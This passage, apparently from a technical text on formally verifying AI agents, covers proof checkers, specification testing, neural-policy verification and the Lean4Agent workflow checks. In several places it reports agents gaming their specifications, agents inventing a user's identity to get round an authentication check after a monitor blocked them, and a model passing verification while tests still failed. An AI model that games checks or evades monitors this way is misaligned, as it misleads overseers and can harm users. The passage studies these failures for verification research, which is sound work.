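In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs are nearly worthless because nobody would ever read them. Mathematicians grow confident in a theorem, they said, if it survives while others read the proof, look for mistakes, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work. A proof about a program is long and dull, and it concerns only that program, so nobody wants to read it or build on it. They concluded that there is little reason to believe such a proof.

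The proofs are now far longer than anyone could have written in 1979. One reader of Schneier's blog post about the Signal work asked who was going to read it all. Nobody has to, because a proof assistant checks every step. Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), thinks it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which verifies a small operating system with the help of AI agents, lists not having to inspect the proofs as a benefit. The checker is a small program that many people use for many proofs, so it gets the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a proof needs.

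Their objection is much stronger against the part that a checker takes as given. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions. That is only 0.4 per cent of the total, but it would fill about 500 printed pages, and such definitions can contain errors. While verifying the small operating system, the researchers found 11 bugs in it and one in the RISC-V model on which their proofs depended.

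De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that what people want from a program is informal and the program is formal, so someone has to get from one to the other without a proof. Machine checking doesn't change this. AI may even make that step harder to get right, because AI agents leave people with a gap in their understanding of the programs the agents write, as Gavran (2026) observes in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*. In 1979 the programmer at least knew the code and might notice that the specification didn't match it.

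### Examining the specification

One can test a goal directly, without running any program, by listing outcomes and checking whether the goal is true of the right ones. For a tree of thickness 5 next to a house:

| Outcome | Wanted? | *thickness* ≥ 0 | *thickness*(S₀) ≤ 3 → *thickness* = 0 | *thickness* = 0 | *thickness* = 0 ∧ ¬*OnHouse* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still standing | no | true | true | false | false |
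| Down on the lawn | yes | true | true | true | true |
| Down on the house | no | true | true | true | false |

All four goals are true in the lawn case, so checking them there can't expose the defects. Only checking them against the unwanted outcomes can, and someone has to think of the outcome with the house before it can be checked.

A method called Post2Exe automates this kind of test. It turns the condition a program should guarantee into a small program, and runs that on correct and incorrect answers. Vempaty and colleagues applied it, as one of four checks, to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests. Of these, 535 (40.7 per cent) passed all four checks. A correct program can therefore have a specification that an incorrect program would also satisfy, although failures on the other three checks also lowered the pass rate.

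A theorem's conditions need testing too. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a model that was asked to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the false claim became provable. Asking for one example that meets the condition would have exposed the problem.

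Finding one input that meets a proof's condition isn't always enough to show that the proof covers the intended cases. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were given a program with a loop that adds up numbers. Some of them proved their claims only for inputs of 0 or less. Many inputs meet that condition, but it excludes the positive ones, which are the ones that matter. The researchers caught this by listing specific inputs that every specification had to cover.

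Another approach is to try to verify a program that is known to be wrong. If the program that does nothing turns out to achieve the goal for the tree, the goal is too weak. Google DeepMind's researchers did something similar with older versions of Signal that contained known flaws, long since repaired. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified. Identifying the flaws matters because a failure to find a proof might only mean that the prover stopped too soon. The method is also limited to the kinds of mistake that somebody thinks to include. A program that stops after three chops exposes the goal that covers only thin trees, but it would not lead anyone to think of the house.

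That leaves review by someone who did not write the specification. Zhai and colleagues tested whether an AI model could do this, using 12 pairs of specifications with proofs. Each pair had one sound version and one defective version. All 24 passed the proof checker, including one with an added rule that skipped the program's faulty code and supplied the right result. The AI reviewer found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound versions. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 76 per cent. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

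A reviewer also needs to work from the original request. If one model misreads the request and then writes both the specification and the program, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that comparing a program with its specification is worthwhile only if the two have independent origins. Some teams now keep humans in charge of the models and specifications, as in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), where agents wrote proofs about a compression library. For the tree, the reviewer should talk to the owner and look at the garden, because neither D nor W mentions a house.

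## Agents that choose their actions with neural networks

All the programs so far, including those that AI models wrote, have been text that a person could read. The proof for the loop W used the test *thickness* > 0, which somebody wrote to determine when the agent chops. A neural network has no such test. It takes numbers that describe the current state, combines them using weights adjusted in training, and gives each available action a score. The agent performs the action with the highest score. Researchers call a function from states to actions a policy.

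A network is still a program. Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation*, writes a small network with two inputs as thirteen lines of code. The code reads the inputs and, at the end, compares the result with a threshold. Every other line either computes a weighted sum or replaces a negative sum with 0. A neuron that does this replacement is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

Suppose the tree-chopping agent has a gauge that measures the remaining thickness *x*, and training has produced this network:

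```
h1          =  max(0, x)
h2          =  max(0, x − 100)
score_chop  =  h1 − 2 × h2
score_stop  =  0.5
```

Up to a thickness of 100, h2 is 0 and the score for chopping is *x*, so the agent chops at every thickness from 1 to 100 and stops at 0. Above 100, the score is *x* − 2(*x* − 100), or 200 − *x*. At 199 the score is 1, and the agent still chops. At 200 the score is 0, so the agent stops with the tree still standing.

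The induction on thickness still works here if each chop removes a unit. All it needs to know about the network is that the agent chops at every thickness from 1 up to some limit N. To check this, a solver looks for a counterexample, which is a whole number *x* that satisfies

```
1 ≤ x ≤ N
∧ h1 = max(0, x)  ∧  h2 = max(0, x − 100)
∧ h1 − 2 × h2 ≤ 0.5
```

With N = 199 there is no solution, so the agent fells every tree up to 199 units thick. With N = 200, the solver returns *x* = 200.

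Each "max" has two cases, so this formula has at most four combinations of cases. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but the work still grows quickly with the size of the network.

Larger networks are also harder to understand. The number 100 is easy to spot in the four lines above, as it was in the program that gives up after 100 chops. The formula for a large network is just as exact, but nobody can tell from reading it why the agent acts as it does, so anyone who wants a proof has to find the invariant or measure somewhere else.

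### Proving that a neural policy stays safe

Each decision an agent makes determines the state in which it makes the next one, so checking a run requires more than checking one decision. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, handle whole runs by grouping states. They start from a list of yes-or-no conditions, called predicates, such as "the thickness is at least 5". All states with the same answers form one abstract state.

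The method then draws an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy can get from some state in A to some state in B in one step. For each possible arrow, a solver checks whether A contains a state where the network selects a particular action and that action leads into B. This check includes one constraint for every neuron. If no series of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

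A general-purpose solver was far too slow for these questions, so Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann let the whole-number variables take any real value, which allowed them to use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If no real-number solution exists, no whole-number solution exists either. If Marabou finds a solution in which a variable is 3.4, they run it again with the variable at most 3, and then with it at least 4.

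The experiments used policies trained for a racetrack, a blocks world, a sliding-tile puzzle and a truck crossing a bridge. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In the blocks world, the method proved the policies safe from every starting state once the predicates captured everything except the cost of moves. In the tile puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract starting states safe. On the racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, and by then the abstraction no longer saved any work.

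Verifying a domain with a neural policy was sometimes faster than verifying it with every action allowed. The agent visits fewer states when it follows one policy, and for these small networks that could save more time than the extra constraints added.

The method proves only safety, because grouping states can add endless runs that no real agent has, as merging all the positive thicknesses into "standing" did. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann also let a policy select an impossible action, which ends the run. A policy that does this on its first move is therefore safe but makes no progress toward its goal.

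According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), the method is limited in practice because it needs the network's weights, a formal model of the domain, and someone to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) removed the last requirement in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their version starts with very few predicates and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. If no real run follows that path, it adds predicates that rule the path out and searches again.

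The most recent version adds probabilities. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state, in the worst case over the starting states and any choices that the environment makes. In their blocks world, a block may drop onto the table during a move, and too many blocks on the table is unsafe. These are some of the results:

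| Task | Neurons in each of two hidden layers | Probability of reaching an unsafe state | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8 hours 43 minutes |

The networks are no larger than they were in 2022. Of 32 combinations of task and policy, the method completed 16 within its limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. In 10 of those 16, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was at least 0.95, so the method showed that the policy is dangerous. General probabilistic model checkers between them solved only one of the 32.

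### Certificates that the agent reaches its goal

To prove that an agent achieves its goal, we need something like the measure for W, which fell on every pass through the loop. When chance affects the outcome, a measure may sometimes rise, but it can still be useful if it falls on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, use such a measure to prove that a policy reaches a target, without entering an unsafe state first, with probability at least *p*. Their certificate is a function V that gives every state a number and meets four conditions:

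```
V ≥ 0              in every state
V ≤ 1              in every starting state
V ≥ 1/(1 − p)      in every unsafe state

average V after the next step  ≤  V − ε
                   in every state outside the target
                   where V ≤ 1/(1 − p)
```

Here ε is some fixed number greater than 0. V cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, because it is never negative. So with probability 1, either the run reaches the target or V climbs to 1/(1 − *p*). Let *q* be the probability that V climbs that high first. The average value of V when one of these first happens is at least *q*/(1 − *p*). But V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so this average is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1 − *p*. The run therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least *p*.

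Suppose a tree of at most 10 units stands next to a greenhouse. Each chop removes a unit with probability 0.8 and misses with probability 0.19. With probability 0.01, the axe head flies off through the glass. For a tree of thickness *n* and an intact greenhouse, let V be *n*/10, and let V be 8 once the glass is broken. The average fall in V after a chop is

```
0.8 × 0.1  −  0.01 × (8 − n/10)  =  0.001 × n
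```

which is at least 0.001 while the tree is standing. If *p* is 0.87, then 1/(1 − *p*) is about 7.7, and V is above that when the glass is broken. All four conditions hold, so the agent fells the tree without breaking the glass with probability at least 0.87. The exact probability is (0.8/0.81)¹⁰, or about 0.883, so the certificate is slightly pessimistic.

Guessing a suitable V is much harder for a realistic control task, so Žikelić and colleagues train two networks together, one for the policy and one for V. A verifier then checks the conditions at points on a grid over the state space. The functions involved have a known limit on how fast they can change, so passing a slightly stricter test at the grid points proves the conditions for every state in between. Any points that fail are added to the training data, and the process repeats. The four conditions are enough for the proof, so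 nobody has to understand why either network works.

Both networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. With a limit of three hours per run, the method proved success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for balancing a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for steering past two obstacles. Unlike the results from predicate abstraction, these prove that the agent achieves its goal with a given probability, so it may still fail on some runs. The proofs assume a stated equation for how the system moves and a stated distribution of disturbances.

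Žikelić and colleagues also tested the method on poorly trained policies. When they kept the policy fixed and trained only the certificate, the method failed on all three tasks. When they trained the policy too, it proved 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacles, but still failed on the pendulum. The method was therefore better at producing a policy with a proof than at verifying an existing policy.

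A grid also limits how many variables the state can have. With 100 points per variable, a grid over two variables has 10,000 points, and a grid over ten has 10²⁰.

### Verifying the workflow around a language model

A policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 4,096 weights between those layers, while Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small language model, has about 31 billion weights in total. A language-model agent may also have to repair software or read research papers, tasks for which no domain theory lists every action and its effects. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore verifies the workflow around the model and leaves the inside of the model out of the proof. The workflow is a graph of steps connected by branches and loops, and each step has a written instruction for the model.

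The first of the framework's three layers checks the graph's structure, much as a compiler checks a program. In one faulty workflow, four searches run in parallel and the next step reads their results, but no step passes those results out of the parallel branches. The proof assistant Lean reports that the variables for those results are unavailable.

The second layer gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, as in the Hoare triples for ordinary programs, and checks that every precondition follows from what earlier steps establish. Suppose a language model controls the tree-chopping robot. Its first instruction is to estimate the tree's thickness from a photograph and save the number, and its second is to chop that many times. If the first step doesn't save the number, nothing establishes the second step's precondition, and the check fails.

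The proof needs some assumption about what the model does at each step. Wang and colleagues call theirs LLMExec:

```
for every step i and every context Π,
    if Π satisfies the precondition of step i,
    then there is a context Π′ that the model can produce from Π
         and that satisfies the postcondition of step i
```

The assumption is only that each step can produce a good result, so it follows at most that the whole workflow can have a good run. This is like the existence claim for Golog programs, which *chop*\* satisfies even though it may stop while the tree is still standing. The robot's workflow passes the check even if the model usually misjudges the thickness.

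A workflow can therefore pass the check and still fail often. The 12 workflows in the main experiments contain 165 annotated steps, or about 14 each. If each of 14 steps establishes its postcondition with probability 0.97, independently of the others, all 14 do so in only about 65 per cent of runs. If LLMExec used "always" instead of "can", the proof would cover every run, but the assumption would be false of any current language model. Wang and colleagues present LLMExec as a modelling assumption, and call a workflow that passes the check self-contained relative to its stated conditions.

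The third layer examines an actual run to see which steps met their postconditions. Lean or a short Python program can check many of these, such as whether a file contains the right text. Another language model judges the rest, such as whether there is enough evidence that a repair is complete. Of the 1,460 conditions in the 12 workflows, 158 needed this kind of judgement.

A language model also writes the conditions. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,460 by hand and found 36 errors, nearly all of them conditions that were too permissive. Correcting them did not change whether any workflow passed.

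### Do verified workflows work better?

To find out, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 generate 40 workflows, then ran the second-layer check on them. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly picked three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five models. One benchmark was 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench Verified, each a real software fault that would typically take an engineer more than an hour to fix. The other was 100 questions from ELAIP-Bench, a multiple-choice test about recent AI papers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

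| Model | SWE-Bench, workflow passed | SWE-Bench, workflow failed | ELAIP-Bench, workflow passed | ELAIP-Bench, workflow failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5 | 58.0 | 50.7 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 60.0 | 32.7 | 35.7 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 49.3 | 38.0 | 42.0 | 36.7 |
| Average | 58.3 | 43.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |

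Workflows that passed did better by an average of 14.80 percentage points on SWE-Bench (95% confidence interval 10.00 to 19.60) and 9.07 points on ELAIP-Bench (5.66 to 13.07).

With only three workflows in each group, the ones that passed might have been better in other ways. For example, they tended to have better retry loops. A smaller experiment addresses this by repairing the fault the check found. In one failing workflow, later steps referred to earlier findings but had no access to the earlier conversation. Giving them access raised GPT-5.2's score from 52 to 62 per cent and GLM-5's from 48 to 60. Repairing a similar fault in an ELAIP-Bench workflow raised GLM-5's score from 22 to 43 per cent.

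The check is evidently good at finding broken workflows, but the workflows that passed it still failed on about 42 per cent of the software problems and 63 per cent of the questions. LLMExec allows these failures.

### Obstacles to a stronger guarantee

A stronger theorem would cover what the agent does in every run. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's whole task. They list ten open problems. Three concern the specification:

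- Translations from ordinary language into formal language often change the meaning. On one benchmark of planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid notation 96.1 per cent of the time but the right problem only 24.8 per cent of the time, and the best fine-tuned model reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better.
- Writing formal rules takes experts, and there are too many areas of use for experts to cover them all.
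- Most specification languages describe fixed behaviour, while language models behave partly at random.

Three more concern verification:

- Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and a software repair can take hundreds.
- Methods that check a plan in advance need a finite graph, but most agents make up their plans as they go.
- Checking agents one at a time misses faults that arise between them, such as one agent's error spreading to others.

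The remaining four concern what happens when a system detects a violation, and how to measure the result:

- Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.
- Most systems can block an action or abort the task, but cannot construct a safe alternative plan.
- An attacker can target the verifier itself, and nobody has systematically tested complete systems against such attacks.
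- No benchmark measures how much a method verifies, how much it slows the agent down, and how often the agent completes its task safely.

In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents found another, such as inventing a user's identity to get past an authentication check. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax.

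Enforcing rules may not have to reduce task performance. While the model is still generating an action, a system called Agent-C steers it to one that the rules permit. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and a measure of task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

These numbers are all fairly uncertain. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest of four certainty ratings, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Most of the claims, including the one about the verifier tax, are based on one or two studies in narrow settings.

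The proposal for guaranteed safe AI would have to overcome the specification problems as well as find an adequate world model.

### One success and eight in a row

When no theorem covers every run of a language-model agent, repeated trials are the main evidence of its reliability. The model usually picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. A benchmark score based on one attempt at each task doesn't measure this variation.

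Two measures do, and they answer very different questions. One, usually written pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The other, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

```
pass@k  =  1 − (1 − p)^k
pass^k  =  p^k
```

| Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
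|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% |
| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.2% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed eight times in a row less than half the time. These measures correspond to the optimistic and pessimistic definitions of success from the first section, except that they cover *k* runs rather than all possible runs. As *k* grows, pass^*k* falls towards 0 for any agent that ever fails.

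Two agents with the same benchmark average can have different pass^*k* scores, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on every task averages 90 per cent and succeeds eight times in a row on 43 per cent of tasks. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90 per cent of tasks. Any other agent with that average falls between these two. The second agent is also much easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

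The scores for verified workflows allow a wider range of reliability. GPT-5.2 averaged 62.7 per cent on the hard software problems with workflows that passed verification. If attempts are independent, the share of these problems it would solve eight times in a row could be anywhere from 2.4 to 62.7 per cent. Only repeated attempts at the same problem with the same workflow could narrow that range.

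Estimating pass^8 with any precision takes more than eight attempts at each task. The estimate can be calculated as the probability that eight of those attempts, chosen at random, are all successes. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts, this happens only when the one failure is among the two attempts left out, so the estimate is 20 per cent. Raising the success rate to the eighth power, which here gives 0.9⁸ or 43 per cent, is a worse method because its answers are too high on average.

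Even eight successes out of eight are weak evidence, because the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound gives an upper limit of 31 per cent for the failure rate on that task.

Whether pass@*k* or pass^*k* matters more depends on how much harm a failed attempt does and whether anyone can detect it. If a program can test each attempt and undo the bad ones, the agent can keep trying. An agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would fail five times in a row about 1 per cent of the time. But if a failed attempt sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the agent may not be able to try again.

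Retrying also relies on the test being accurate. Suppose each attempt produces a good result with probability 0.6, and the test accepts every good result and one bad result in ten. The probability that an attempt produces a bad result that the test accepts is then 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.04. About 6 per cent of the results the agent delivers (0.04 / 0.64) are therefore bad, and allowing more attempts doesn't reduce that percentage.

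This kind of error occurred in the Lean4Agent experiments. While repairing a fault in the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 dealt with a symptom instead of the cause. The agent passed the workflow's verification step although some of the tests were still failing. The third layer traced the failure to that step. With a revised instruction to trace the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, the agent succeeded on its next attempt.
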